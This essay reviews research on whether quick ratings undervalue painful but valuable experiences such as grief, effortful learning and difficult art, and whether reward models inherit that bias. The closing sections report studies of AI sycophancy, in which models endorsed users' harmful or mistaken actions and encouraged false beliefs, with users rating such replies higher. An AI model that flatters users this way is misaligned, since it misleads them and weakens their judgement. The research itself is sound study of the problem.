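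People may also dampen a good mood to protect themselves. *Dampening of Positive Affect Serves an Emotional Contrast Avoidance Function* reports that adults who were keener to avoid sharp drops in mood tended to dampen their good feelings more. A hedonist can explain this, because they give up some pleasure now to avoid a worse shock later. But people with contra-hedonic goals also dampened their feelings more, even after the researchers accounted for the desire to avoid such drops.

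In 2008, Maya Tamir, Christopher Mitchell and James Gross tested whether people want to feel angry when anger is useful. They told people they were about to play either a violent computer game about killing enemies or a peaceful one about serving customers in a restaurant. People expecting the violent game were more interested in listening to angry music and recalling events that had made them angry. Anger also helped people play the violent game better, but not the peaceful one. In this experiment, people wanted anger mainly when they had a use for it.

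In *Should people pursue feelings that feel good or feelings that do good*, Tamir and Ford compared what people wanted to feel in general with what they wanted to feel in confrontations and collaborations. People who generally wanted more happiness and less anger had greater well-being, but so did people who wanted anger specifically when it could be useful. Since this is a correlation, it may show only that people who are doing well judge situations better.

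Sadness can have a social use. Roni Porat and colleagues (2016) used two surveys and two experiments to study Israelis' feelings about their national Memorial Day. People with a stronger need to belong had a stronger desire to feel sad with the rest of the nation, and their expectation that sadness would bring social benefits helped explain why.

Porat's results show that a social motive for sadness needn't make the sadness merely a means to companionship. Someone at the ceremony, for example, might refuse a pill that would give her all the companionship and none of the sadness, because she wants to mourn with other people and can't do that cheerfully. The widow might want to cry with her sister for the same reason. The results don't show how many people would refuse the pill.

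Tamir, Schwartz and colleagues (2017), in *The secret to happiness*, surveyed 2,324 people in eight countries about the emotions they felt, the emotions they wanted to feel, and their well-being. People who more often felt the emotions they wanted to feel were happier. This was true even of people who wanted to feel more unpleasant emotions, or fewer pleasant ones, than they did. The unpleasant emotions included anger and hatred, so the result may not apply to grief. A person may see anger as the right response to cruelty and be disappointed in herself if she doesn't feel it.

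These results fit desire theory, because people's well-being seems to depend partly on whether they feel the emotions they want to feel. A hedonist can reply that feeling the right emotion is itself satisfying. The survey can't settle that dispute, and it can't show whether feeling the emotions they wanted made people happier or whether happier people were more content with the emotions they had.

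What people want to feel also depends on where they grew up. In *Feeling Happy and Sad at the Same Time*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2016) studied Han and Mongolian Chinese students at a university in Shanghai. Among the Han students, those who wanted to restrain their good feelings during a happy event had more mixed emotions than those who didn't. The Mongolian students showed no such difference. The groups were small, but an assistant shouldn't assume that everyone wants a happy occasion to feel purely happy.

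### Effort

The student's half-hour of hard work is unpleasant in a different way. Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola described an "effort paradox" in 2018. People usually take the easier of two routes to the same reward, but they also climb mountains and do crosswords, where the difficulty is much of the attraction.

Louise David, Eliana Vassena and Erik Bijleveld (2024) combined 170 studies with 4,670 participants in 29 countries and found that the more mental effort a task took, the more negative feeling people reported. The tasks ranged from laboratory tests to equipment trials, and the pattern held for nearly every type of person and task they compared. This supports the case against quick ratings, because it suggests that valuable mental effort will often be unpleasant at the time. However, researchers or employers had set most of these tasks, and people may feel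 differently about puzzles they choose themselves.

People who first make an effort only for a reward can learn to want the effort itself. In 2022, Georgia Clay and colleagues rewarded some participants for trying hard at a memory task, then let everyone choose the difficulty of some maths problems, which they knew would earn them nothing more. Those whose rewards had depended on effort chose harder problems. The researchers found this in a laboratory experiment with 121 people and in online experiments with 1,457 more.

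The distinction between wanting something for its results and wanting it for itself is less sharp than it seems, because the first can turn into the second. John Stuart Mill thought that people first want money for what it buys and later want it for its own sake. A student might start working through problems to pass an exam and later dislike being given the answers. If asked whether she wants the work for itself or for its results, she would answer differently at the start of the school year than at the end. But she may also learn to avoid effort if it never produces results, and frustrating hints that don't help her solve the problem could teach her that.

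Effort may also make activities seem more meaningful. In experiments that Aidan Campbell, Yiyi Wang and Inzlicht reported in 2025, people did easier or harder versions of tasks, including some that had little point. Those who had to work harder tended to find the tasks more meaningful. They may partly have been justifying the effort they had already made, and finding a task more meaningful isn't the same as wanting to do it again.

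Paul Bloom makes a similar argument about work in *The Sweet Spot* (2021). According to John Kaag's *Touché-ing the Void* in The American Scholar, Bloom cites a survey that asked more than two million people about their jobs and how much meaning they had in their lives. Clergy reported the most meaning, followed by people in the military, social workers and library workers. Bloom points out that these jobs involve personal engagement and some difficulty, without much pay or status. But most of them also involve helping people, which may be what makes them meaningful. Doubling a social worker's paperwork would make the job harder, but probably not more meaningful.

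The student might want the hint for several reasons. If she only wants to understand mechanics, she values the effort only for what it teaches her, and she should welcome an explanation that taught her equally well in five minutes. If she wants to solve the problem herself, no explanation can replace doing so, although she would happily give up the frustration. Research on effort supports both possibilities, but it gives little reason to think that students want the frustration itself.

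### Grief and recovery

Many people defend the pain of grief as necessary for recovery. On this view, the widow has to feel her loss fully, or she will suffer more later. The idea goes back to Sigmund Freud's 1917 essay "Mourning and Melancholia", which described mourning as the slow and painful work of detaching oneself from the dead. If this idea is right, a reply that distracts her may feel kind but delays her recovery.

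In 1989 Camille Wortman and Roxane Silver reviewed the research and found little support for the belief that everyone must feel intense distress and work through a loss. Margaret and Wolfgang Stroebe then followed 30 widows and 30 widowers for about two years. Widowers who confronted their grief adjusted better than those who avoided it, but confronting grief made no difference to depression among widows. In 2002 the Stroebes and other colleagues reported that talking or writing about emotions didn't help bereaved people recover faster.

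George Bonanno and colleagues had unusually good evidence because their 2002 study began before anyone was bereaved. Researchers interviewed older married people in the Detroit area, then interviewed 205 of them again 6 and 18 months after their spouses died. About 46% had few symptoms of depression at all three interviews. Only about 11% became depressed after the death and then recovered, the course many people expect grief to take. About 16% became depressed and stayed depressed, and about 10% had been depressed before the death and improved after it.

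The people with few symptoms didn't seem to have had colder marriages, and very few people in the study showed the delayed grief that theories of grief work predict. Most of those with few symptoms had pangs of grief and yearning in the early months, but could still work, enjoy company and take comfort in memories of the person who had died. Dan Moller's worry about quick recovery is about people like these.

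Estimates of how common such resilience is depend on how researchers measure it. Frank Infurna and Suniya Luthar (2016) reanalysed data from a large German survey that others had used to show that most people are resilient after losing a spouse, getting divorced or losing a job. The earlier method assumed that people in each group changed over time in much the same way. When Infurna and Luthar relaxed that assumption and a related one, resilience went from the most common pattern to the least common. They measured life satisfaction, which can fall a long way without a person becoming depressed.

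Even so, the evidence seriously weakens the claim that the widow must suffer now to recover later. Many people recover without long periods of intense distress, and encouraging everyone to dwell on a loss doesn't reliably help, so someone who recommends the candid reply can't promise that the pain will help her recover. That doesn't make the soothing reply better for her, because avoiding grief went badly for the Stroebes' widowers, and talking about her husband may be worth doing even if it doesn't speed her recovery.

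These studies also mostly measured symptoms and adjustment, not what mourners wanted. A widow with few symptoms may be relieved, or she may feel guilty that she isn't sadder. Another may be glad that she cries, even though crying raises her symptom score on a questionnaire. So the evidence that grief isn't necessary for recovery doesn't show whether people want it for its own sake.

### How often people put feeling good first

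Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues (2020) asked people in nine countries to choose between a happy life, a meaningful life and a psychologically rich one, meaning a life full of varied and interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. About 50% to 70% chose the happy life, depending on the country, while roughly 7% to 17% chose the psychologically rich life, the option that most readily includes unpleasant experiences.

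Forcing people to choose one kind of life makes the other two look less popular than they are. The researchers also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans what they most regretted, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or richer. About 28% of the Americans and 35% of the Koreans said richer. So some people who choose a happy life in the abstract may still want more adventure than they have had. But a rich life need not be painful, since people can have interesting experiences by travelling or making unusual friends.

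Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz and colleagues (2012) described pairs of options to several groups of Americans and asked which option they would choose and which would make them happier. In one pair, a job paid $140,000 but left time for only six hours of sleep a night, while another paid $80,000 and allowed seven and a half. People gave the same answer to both questions about 83% of the time.

The other 17% is evidence that people care about more than their own happiness. Benjamin and colleagues found that a sense of purpose, control over one's life, social status and the happiness of one's family helped explain people's choices even after accounting for how happy they expected to be. But none of these is a desire for pain. Someone who takes the better-paid job puts up with tiredness for the money, and would presumably rather have the money without being tired.

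These choices were also imagined, and in both studies people were predicting their own feelings. But the choices fit well with Riediger's phone reports, in which people nearly always wanted to feel better or go on feeling good. An assistant that knew nothing about a user would usually be right to guess that she would rather not feel bad. The exceptions matter because they are concentrated in certain groups. They are common among people who love sad music or hard puzzles, and may be common among mourners.

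### Chosen and unchosen suffering

Bloom thinks people are wrong to treat all suffering as something to get rid of, but his argument is mainly about suffering that people choose. The American Scholar lists some of his examples of "benign masochism", such as eating painfully spicy food or shovelling snow in the freezing cold for the joy of warming up again. Training for a marathon and raising children are more serious examples. Bloom is much more sceptical about the benefits of unchosen suffering, and doubts the popular idea that terrible events generally make people better or stronger.

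Choice matters partly because it brings control. In a 1988 experiment, Litt found that people could tolerate more pain when they were able to stop it. Someone watching a horror film can look away and a climber can usually turn back, but a widow can't undo her husband's death.

Most of the evidence that people want unpleasant experiences comes from people who chose them. Schubert's listeners picked their own sad songs, and Andrade and Cohen's horror fans already liked horror films. This doesn't show that people would value sadness or fear that someone else chose for them. Even a favourite sad song might lose its appeal if someone else insisted on playing it.

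The three users differ in how much of the negative experience they have chosen. A reader who asks for a devastating story wants to be upset, and an assistant that softened the ending would take away part of what she asked for. A reader who asks only for a story hasn't made that choice. The student may have chosen to study physics but not to spend this evening stuck on a problem, especially if the course is compulsory.

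The widow didn't choose her loss, but she still has some choice about how to live with it. She may want to look at photographs and cry, or to watch a comedy and think about something else. If she asks what her husband's last letter might have meant, she may want a candid conversation, however much it hurts. But if she asks how to stop hurting, an assistant that keeps her thinking about him because other people value their sorrow is imposing suffering she didn't choose.

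## How well quick ratings track learning and artistic value

If quick ratings undervalue things that are hard or unpleasant, researchers should find the error wherever they can measure the benefit independently. Education is the best test, because students can estimate how much they learned and then take an exam. Art is harder to test, because people don't agree on an equivalent measure of its value.

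### Physics students who learned more and felt they learned less

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) compared two ways of teaching introductory physics at Harvard. The researchers randomly divided students into two groups for two classes late in the term. In the class on static equilibrium, one group worked on problems themselves, a method called active learning, while the other heard a polished lecture. The groups swapped methods for the next class, on fluids.

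*Are students learning as much as they think they are?* (Deslauriers, 2020) compared an active class with a lecture that used the same slides, handouts and solutions. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups for about five minutes and then heard a five-minute solution. In the lecture, the instructor spent the full ten minutes explaining the solution clearly and smoothly. After each class, students reported how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by a researcher who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

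The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active learning than after a lecture, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average student in the active class outscored about 68% of the lecture students but had a stronger feeling of learning than only about 29%. Students also enjoyed the lecture more and were more likely to wish all their physics courses were taught that way, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*.

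Under the same bell-curve assumption, a gap of this size means that a randomly chosen lecture student would report a stronger feeling of learning than a randomly chosen active student about 65% of the time. If raters preferred one kind of reply over another at that rate, and an assistant started out giving both equally often, training at beta = 0.1 would make the preferred kind more than 99% of its replies.

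Deslauriers told Inside Higher Ed that students liked the active class and felt they learned from it, but felt more positive about a very polished lecture. Separate thumbs-up ratings might therefore have shown approval of both. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports a survey in which 67.5% of students in courses with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based courses.

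### Effort as a misleading clue

Deslauriers and his colleagues interviewed 17 of the students. Fourteen mentioned frustration and confusion in the active class, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. The researchers think students took their struggle as a sign that they were learning little and the lecturer's fluency as a sign that they understood. Students who thought the instructor taught effectively also felt they had learned more, and once the researchers accounted for this, the teaching method made no significant difference to that feeling. This is weak evidence about the cause, because "the instructor was effective" and "I learned a great deal" are such similar statements.

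In three studies, Kirk-Johnson and colleagues (2019, *Perceiving effort as poor learning*) had people try two ways of studying, rate them, and choose one for future use. Those who found a method more effortful tended to rate it as less effective, which made them less likely to choose it. In the study that measured long-term memory, those who chose the more effortful method tended to remember more.

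This differs from counting pain twice, because the physics students seem to have misjudged how much the teaching was worth, and better information might correct that. In another course, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start of term about why effort can feel like failure. By the end of term, more than 65% of students said they felt better about the effectiveness of active learning. There was no comparison group, so a term of active classes might have changed their minds without the talk.

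Students who already knew more physics were better at judging how much they had learned. The students who most need a tutor are therefore probably the worst at rating whether it is helping them.

### Desirable difficulties

The psychologist Robert Bjork introduced the term "desirable difficulties" in 1994 for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them remember and use the material later. Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing different kinds of problems, and trying to recall a text instead of rereading it. Recalling something with effort strengthens the memory more than seeing it again does. A difficulty is desirable only if the learner can usually overcome it.

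In 2006 Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had some students spend four periods reading a short passage, while others spent one period reading it and three trying to recall it. The students took a memory test either five minutes or a week later.

| Method | Remembered after five minutes | Remembered after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Four periods of reading | 83% | 40% |
| One of reading, three of recall | 71% | 61% |

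The students who only read were also more confident that they would remember the passage a week later. But rereading had worked better after five minutes, so even a student who judged her current knowledge perfectly would have preferred it. A quick rating can therefore favour the easier method even when students judge their current knowledge correctly.

People can also misjudge a method after seeing how well it worked. In 2008 Nate Kornell and Bjork taught people to recognize the styles of twelve landscape painters. They showed some painters' works one painter at a time and mixed the other painters' works together. Most people were better at identifying new paintings by the artists whose works had been mixed. Yet after the test, most thought that seeing each painter's work together had been at least as helpful. Bjork, Dunlosky and Kornell (2012) conclude in a review that intuition is an unreliable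 guide to managing one's own learning.

But students also give low ratings to difficulties that don't help them learn. Deslauriers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Viewers of the poor lecturer expected to remember less, but remembered just as much. So an assistant that learns from ratings to explain things clearly may become more pleasant to use without teaching any less. Clear explanations do harm when they replace work that the student needed to do.

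### Grades now and grades later

Scott Carrell and James West studied teaching at the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to instructors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exams. They reported in 2010 that students of less experienced calculus instructors tended to get better grades in that course but do worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Students of instructors with higher student ratings also tended to do better in the current course and worse in later ones.

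The ratings therefore predicted results in the same term reasonably well but were misleading about results the next year. Carrell and West suggest that less experienced instructors may have kept closely to the exam material, while experienced ones taught a deeper understanding. If so, the ratings missed the benefit of the better teaching because it came later, and it isn't clear that students found that teaching more unpleasant.

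Other research suggests that teaching evaluations are unreliable rather than biased against difficulty. In 2017 Bob Uttl and colleagues reanalysed studies of courses in which several instructors taught the same material to different groups, and found essentially no relation between ratings and learning. That is a serious problem for anyone who uses ratings to choose teachers.

### Hints and answers from an AI tutor

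*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial comparing hints with full solutions among nearly a thousand high-school students. While working on practice problems in mathematics, some students had only their books and notes; some had GPT Base, a standard chat interface to GPT-4; and some had GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers. The students then took an exam without any help.

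| Help during practice | Practice grades, compared with books and notes | Exam grades, compared with books and notes | How students thought they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | Learned as much as others |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same | Did better than others |

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes the students' impressions and reports that most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, and students often copied its mistakes.

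Both groups overestimated how well they had done. But students who got hints thought they had done especially well, and they did do better on the exam than students who could get answers. Ratings based on these impressions would have correctly favoured the hints, which is evidence against a general bias toward whatever is easiest.

Teachers had supplied GPT Tutor with correct solutions, so it was more accurate as well as more demanding, which confounds the comparison. Each student also used only one tool, so nobody had to choose between a hint and an answer while stuck on a problem. The students may have valued the hints partly because they had so much success with them during practice. A student who got a hint and still couldn't solve the problem might have given a much lower rating.

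### When students judge teaching well

The accuracy of students' judgements also depends on what they are asked. *The Jigsaw teaching method compared to traditional teaching* reports a randomized trial in which some anatomy and physiology students learned by the jigsaw method, where each member of a group masters one part of the material and teaches it to the rest. Only 42% of them thought the activity would improve their grades, compared with 87% of those taught traditionally, but test results didn't differ significantly. When asked how well the teaching had helped them understand the material, the two groups gave similar answers, consistent with their test results.

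This trial is close to the comparison needed to test the charge, since the two methods were apparently equally effective but one was more demanding for students. Students would have rated the more demanding method lower if they based their ratings on the grades they expected, but not if they based them on how well they understood the material.

Sometimes a more demanding teaching method improves both learning and students' ratings. In a flipped classroom, students study the material beforehand and use class time for exercises and discussion. The review of earlier work in *Can active learning techniques simultaneously develop students' hard and soft skills?* reports that several studies found flipped classes improved both grades and students' sense of how much they were learning, though others found that satisfaction did not rise with grades.

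Not every lesson should be hard. Logan McCarty, who taught half of the Harvard physics classes, told The Hechinger Report that watching Roger Federer can get people excited about tennis but won't make them great players. He lectures much more in a course meant to inspire students. A user who asks an assistant about black holes out of curiosity may want something like an inspiring lecture, and if so, her immediate enthusiasm is good evidence that the answer worked.

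### Films for tonight and films for later

People's choices about art can depend on when they will see it. In 1999 Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman asked people to choose from 24 films, some light entertainment and others serious, such as *Schindler's List*. More than half chose a light film to watch that day, but most chose a serious one for a later day.

Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman found a similar pattern in 2009 among customers of an Australian service that rented DVDs by post. Customers kept films they felt they should watch for longer than films they wanted to watch, and often returned the fun ones first even when they had ordered them later. The difference shrank as customers gained experience with the service.

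These studies show that people's preferences change, but they don't show which preference is mistaken. Someone who orders a Holocaust film for next Thursday may be choosing wisely because she isn't swayed by the temptations of the moment, or she may be forgetting how tired she will be after work. Experienced customers may have learned to watch their serious films sooner, or to stop ordering films they wouldn't enjoy.

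Choosing a film is also different from rating one after seeing it. People may put off a harrowing film and still give it top marks afterward. *Schindler's List* has long been among the highest-rated films on IMDb, where the public scores films. Its viewers are probably the people most likely to admire it, so the score doesn't predict what a reluctant viewer would think. But it does show that a painful work can get excellent ratings from a large general audience. If the same holds for stories, the hard story is more at risk of never being requested than of being rated poorly.

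### A model of people who want two things

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model mathematically when people's behaviour is a poor guide to what they want. They compare an online platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad instead, the host could have been more confident that the guest wanted more.

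In the model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side, and sees posts or videos one at a time. Each item is worth v on average to the considered side, as long as that side is still interested, and uses time that would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, the considered side wants to continue with probability q. Once it has had enough, the user can leave only if the impulsive side lets go, and after each item that side carries on with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". Adding up the two stages of a visit gives

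average number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

A visit lasts longer when either q or p rises, but only a higher q makes the user better off. The figures below use v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
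| Much harder to stop | 0.80 | 0.90 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that counts items can't distinguish the second row from the third, although the user gets three times as much from one as from the other. In the last row, the user's considered side foresees that a visit wouldn't be worth it, so the user stays away altogether. Measured engagement would rise steadily and then collapse.

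Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that maximizes engagement isn't the best for users, it either is more moreish than the best content or holds their interest for longer while being worth less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spread a simple answer over ten messages would do the same. They also prove that maximizing engagement is nearly ideal if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Moreish content isn't always bad, since whatever makes a story hard to put down may also make it better.

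The model is about behaviour rather than ratings. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest checking engagement data by asking users how happy they are with the time they just spent, or how much of it they regret. Such a survey would help someone who watched videos until two in the morning and already knows she shouldn't have. It would have helped much less in the Harvard classes, because those students considered the question and got the answer wrong, rather than giving in to an impulse they would have disowned if asked.

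The model also assumes that the considered side's preferences are the person's real ones. This simplifies the mathematics, but it doesn't settle cases such as the film ordered for Thursday or a widow's resolution at the funeral to face her grief.

### Poems that make sense at first reading

In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery compared readers' opinions of real poems and AI imitations. They took five poems by each of ten well-known poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Sylvia Plath, and asked ChatGPT-3.5, by then an old model, to write five in the style of each. They used the first five it produced, without picking the best. In one experiment, reported in Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*, 1,634 people tried to tell the real poems from the imitations and did slightly worse than chance. In another, people rated poems on 14 qualities, including beauty, originality and depth, and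 generally rated the imitations higher.

Porter and Machery think the imitations did better partly because they were easier to understand. When participants explained their guesses about authorship, they said that something "doesn't make sense" more often about the real poems than about the imitations. Difficult poems may reward close study, but about 90% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most.

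In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis finds hardly an original thought or phrase in the fifty imitations. Nearly all have a regular beat, and all but a handful follow one of two simple rhyme schemes. He still accepts Porter and Machery's explanation, and grants that preferring a cheerful, shallow poem may be perfectly reasonable. He suspects that human poets would have done better if the researchers had chosen more accessible ones, such as Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker.

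Readers were therefore probably marking down obscurity more than unhappiness. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, which would baffle most modern readers whatever the poems' mood, and the Plath imitations were pained and angry, like her own poems. Together with the evidence that people love sad music, this suggests that a sad story in plain language may get better quick ratings than a cheerful but obscure one. The charge is about unpleasant experience, so it fits the reader's hard, disturbing story only if being confused is itself unpleasant, or if the disturbing part also lowers the story's rating.

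People given more time don't necessarily agree with experts either. In the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students unsigned poems and about a week to comment on them, and most read each poem several times. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, some students praised a bombastic poem by Alfred Noyes, students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne, and one called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins "the worst poem I have ever read".

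### Whether anything could serve as an exam for art

All of this assumes that Donne's sonnet is better than Noyes's bombast. Davis thinks it is close to objectively true that the real Walt Whitman poem he discusses is better than its imitation, and that measurable criteria would show it to be richer, more sophisticated and more thought-provoking. But a reader can agree that Whitman's poem is more sophisticated and still ask what good that does her. The physics student can't dismiss her exam result as easily, because she took the course to learn physics.

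A sceptic can therefore say that expert taste is only the preference of more educated and confident people. Mill's answer was that experts know both kinds of pleasure, while most people know only one. But people who get nothing from difficult poetry rarely become professors of it. The professors may agree because they were already inclined to like such poems, so their agreement is poor evidence of what an ordinary reader would gain by persevering.

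David Hume proposed another standard in his 1757 essay "Of the Standard of Taste", noting that Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London two thousand years after he pleased them in Athens and Rome. Survival over centuries is harder to dismiss as one group's fashion, although schools and publishers strongly influence which works survive. This standard also can't be used to judge a story that an assistant has just written.

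A more practical test is whether people who neither chose a work nor were taught to admire it like it more or less as they get to know it. In 2003 James Cutting showed that students came to prefer Impressionist paintings they had seen more often, which suggests that familiarity alone can create a taste. In 2013 Aaron Meskin and colleagues repeated the experiment with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter of glowing cottages whom critics despise, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The more often students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, but their liking for the Millais paintings did not decline in this way.

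That result is some evidence against the sceptic, because the students reached something like the critics' opinion just by looking. It also suggests that a first rating can overstate how much people will like an easy work after seeing it repeatedly. But Millais isn't a difficult painter, and one unfashionable artist doesn't represent all bad art. The experiment supports the idea that people can learn to recognize quality with time, but it doesn't show whether they would come to value a work that first confused or upset them.

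## Whether reward models and chatbots show the bias

A rater's reluctance to face painful things affects an assistant's users only if training passes it on to the assistant. It could show up in reward models' scores, chatbots' replies, or users' ratings of those replies.

### Sad words and reward scores

Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models from a public leaderboard the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. A token is a word or a piece of one, and each vocabulary held roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them, including emoji and fragments of computer code.

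Two reward models from the same developer gave different results. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and its lowest to slurs, profanities and words about violence. The other scored "freedom" highest and mostly code fragments lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that the violent words ranked so low because of training for harmlessness. If that training lowers the score of violent words wherever they occur, it could also lower a war story's score, but because of a safety guideline rather than because readers wanted comfort.

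Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with standard lists that rate how positive or negative words are, one of them from −5 to 5. Positive words scored higher, as they should when the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever. But in eight of the ten reward models, the same increase in a word's rating changed the score more among positive words than among negative ones. Suppose each rating point adds 1 point to the score among positive words and 0.4 among negative ones. Going from +2 to +4 then adds 2 points, while going from −4 to −2 adds only 0.8. A reward model like this would separate a warm reply to the widow from a slightly warmer one. It wouldn't necessarily penalize sad replies, but it might score a thoughtful, sorrowful one about the same as a bleak and useless one.

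When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher, and the slope was steeper among them on average. This rules out the explanation that the models simply score negative words lower whatever the prompt. But only five of the ten reward models showed the reversal, so some may remain imprecise about negative words even when the prompt calls for one.

Christian and colleagues think the way developers question raters may contribute to the bias. Developers usually ask which reply is better and hardly ever ask which is worse. People choosing between two holidays pay more attention to the attractions if asked which they would prefer, and to the drawbacks if asked which they would cancel. A developer could check for this effect cheaply by asking half of the raters which reply they would reject.

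Common words also tended to get higher scores than rare ones. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive the words were, this effect remained significant in five of the ten reward models for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Such a bias would lower the scores of writing with an unusual vocabulary, whether it was sad or funny. Porter and Machery's readers similarly preferred poems they could easily understand. However, scores for single tokens are only weak evidence about scores for stories.

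### Replies that take the user's side

Researchers have stronger evidence about sycophancy, which they can study in whole replies. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They used 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that all 2,000 posters were in the wrong.

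The paper's best-known finding is that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, a figure that the news site The Decoder also reports. The 49% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On the requests for advice, people endorsed 39% of the actions, and the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that 39%. Those differences average 48 points, so the models endorsed about 87% of the actions. A relative increase of 48% would bring them only to 58%. On the Reddit posts, the models endorsed 51% of the actions and the human figure was zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated.

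These percentages leave out replies that gave no explicit verdict. A typical model gave one on 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. The models endorsed 47% of the harmful acts on which they gave a verdict, or about one in ten of all the harmful statements. In a draft with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that their findings also hold when they count implicit endorsement.

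In a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with people. In the passages quoted by Simanaitis (2026) in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng objects that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, in which people flatter each other too. Meng adds that a less sycophantic assistant might also seem less empathetic. Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single comparison is perfect, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and much else. They had chosen the judgement of outsiders with no stake in the dispute as their comparison, and they got similar results with paid online workers. They concede that it is an open question whether close friends would agree with the user as often as AI does.

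Meng's objection doesn't affect the paper's three experiments, which compared AI replies with each other. In two of them, people imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, people discussed a quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up to be either sycophantic or critical. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply, in points on a seven-point scale.

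| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

People also wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. Yet people trusted the sycophantic replies more and were more inclined to ask the same source again.

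Training could greatly amplify the seemingly small difference in rated quality. In the live chat, the margin of error implies that individual ratings varied by about 1.4 points around their average. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user's rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random user's rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. If raters chose sycophantic replies at that rate, an assistant that started with half sycophantic and half critical replies would give sycophantic ones about 97% of the time after training at beta = 0.1.

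In the first experiment, half of the replies had a warm, human style and half a neutral, mechanical one. Agreement affected how people rated the quality of a reply, but warmth made no significant difference. People seem to have cared more about a reply's verdict than its tone, which suggests that they don't simply reward whatever feels nice.

The experiments come closest to showing the bias in what they suggest about guilt. Guilt is painful, but someone who has treated a friend badly has good reason to feel it, so it can be a meaningful negative experience, as grief can. The sycophantic replies probably spared people some guilt, and people rated them higher. In a Stanford announcement (2026), Cheng says that AI advice doesn't give people "tough love" by default, and worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations.

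However, none of the main measures recorded how unpleasant a reply was to read. The critical replies also contradicted people, so we can't tell whether ratings fell because the criticism hurt or because people thought it was mistaken. There was also no neutral reply for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as mild endorsement. So praise may have raised the ratings, criticism may have lowered them, or both.

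### What users approve of in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for what they call disempowerment. They counted conversations that could give users false beliefs, lead them to value judgements that weren't their own, or have them act against their values. In some, Claude agreed with a user who believed there was a conspiracy against them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or scripted a user's romantic messages word for word. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

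Sharma and colleagues then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds.

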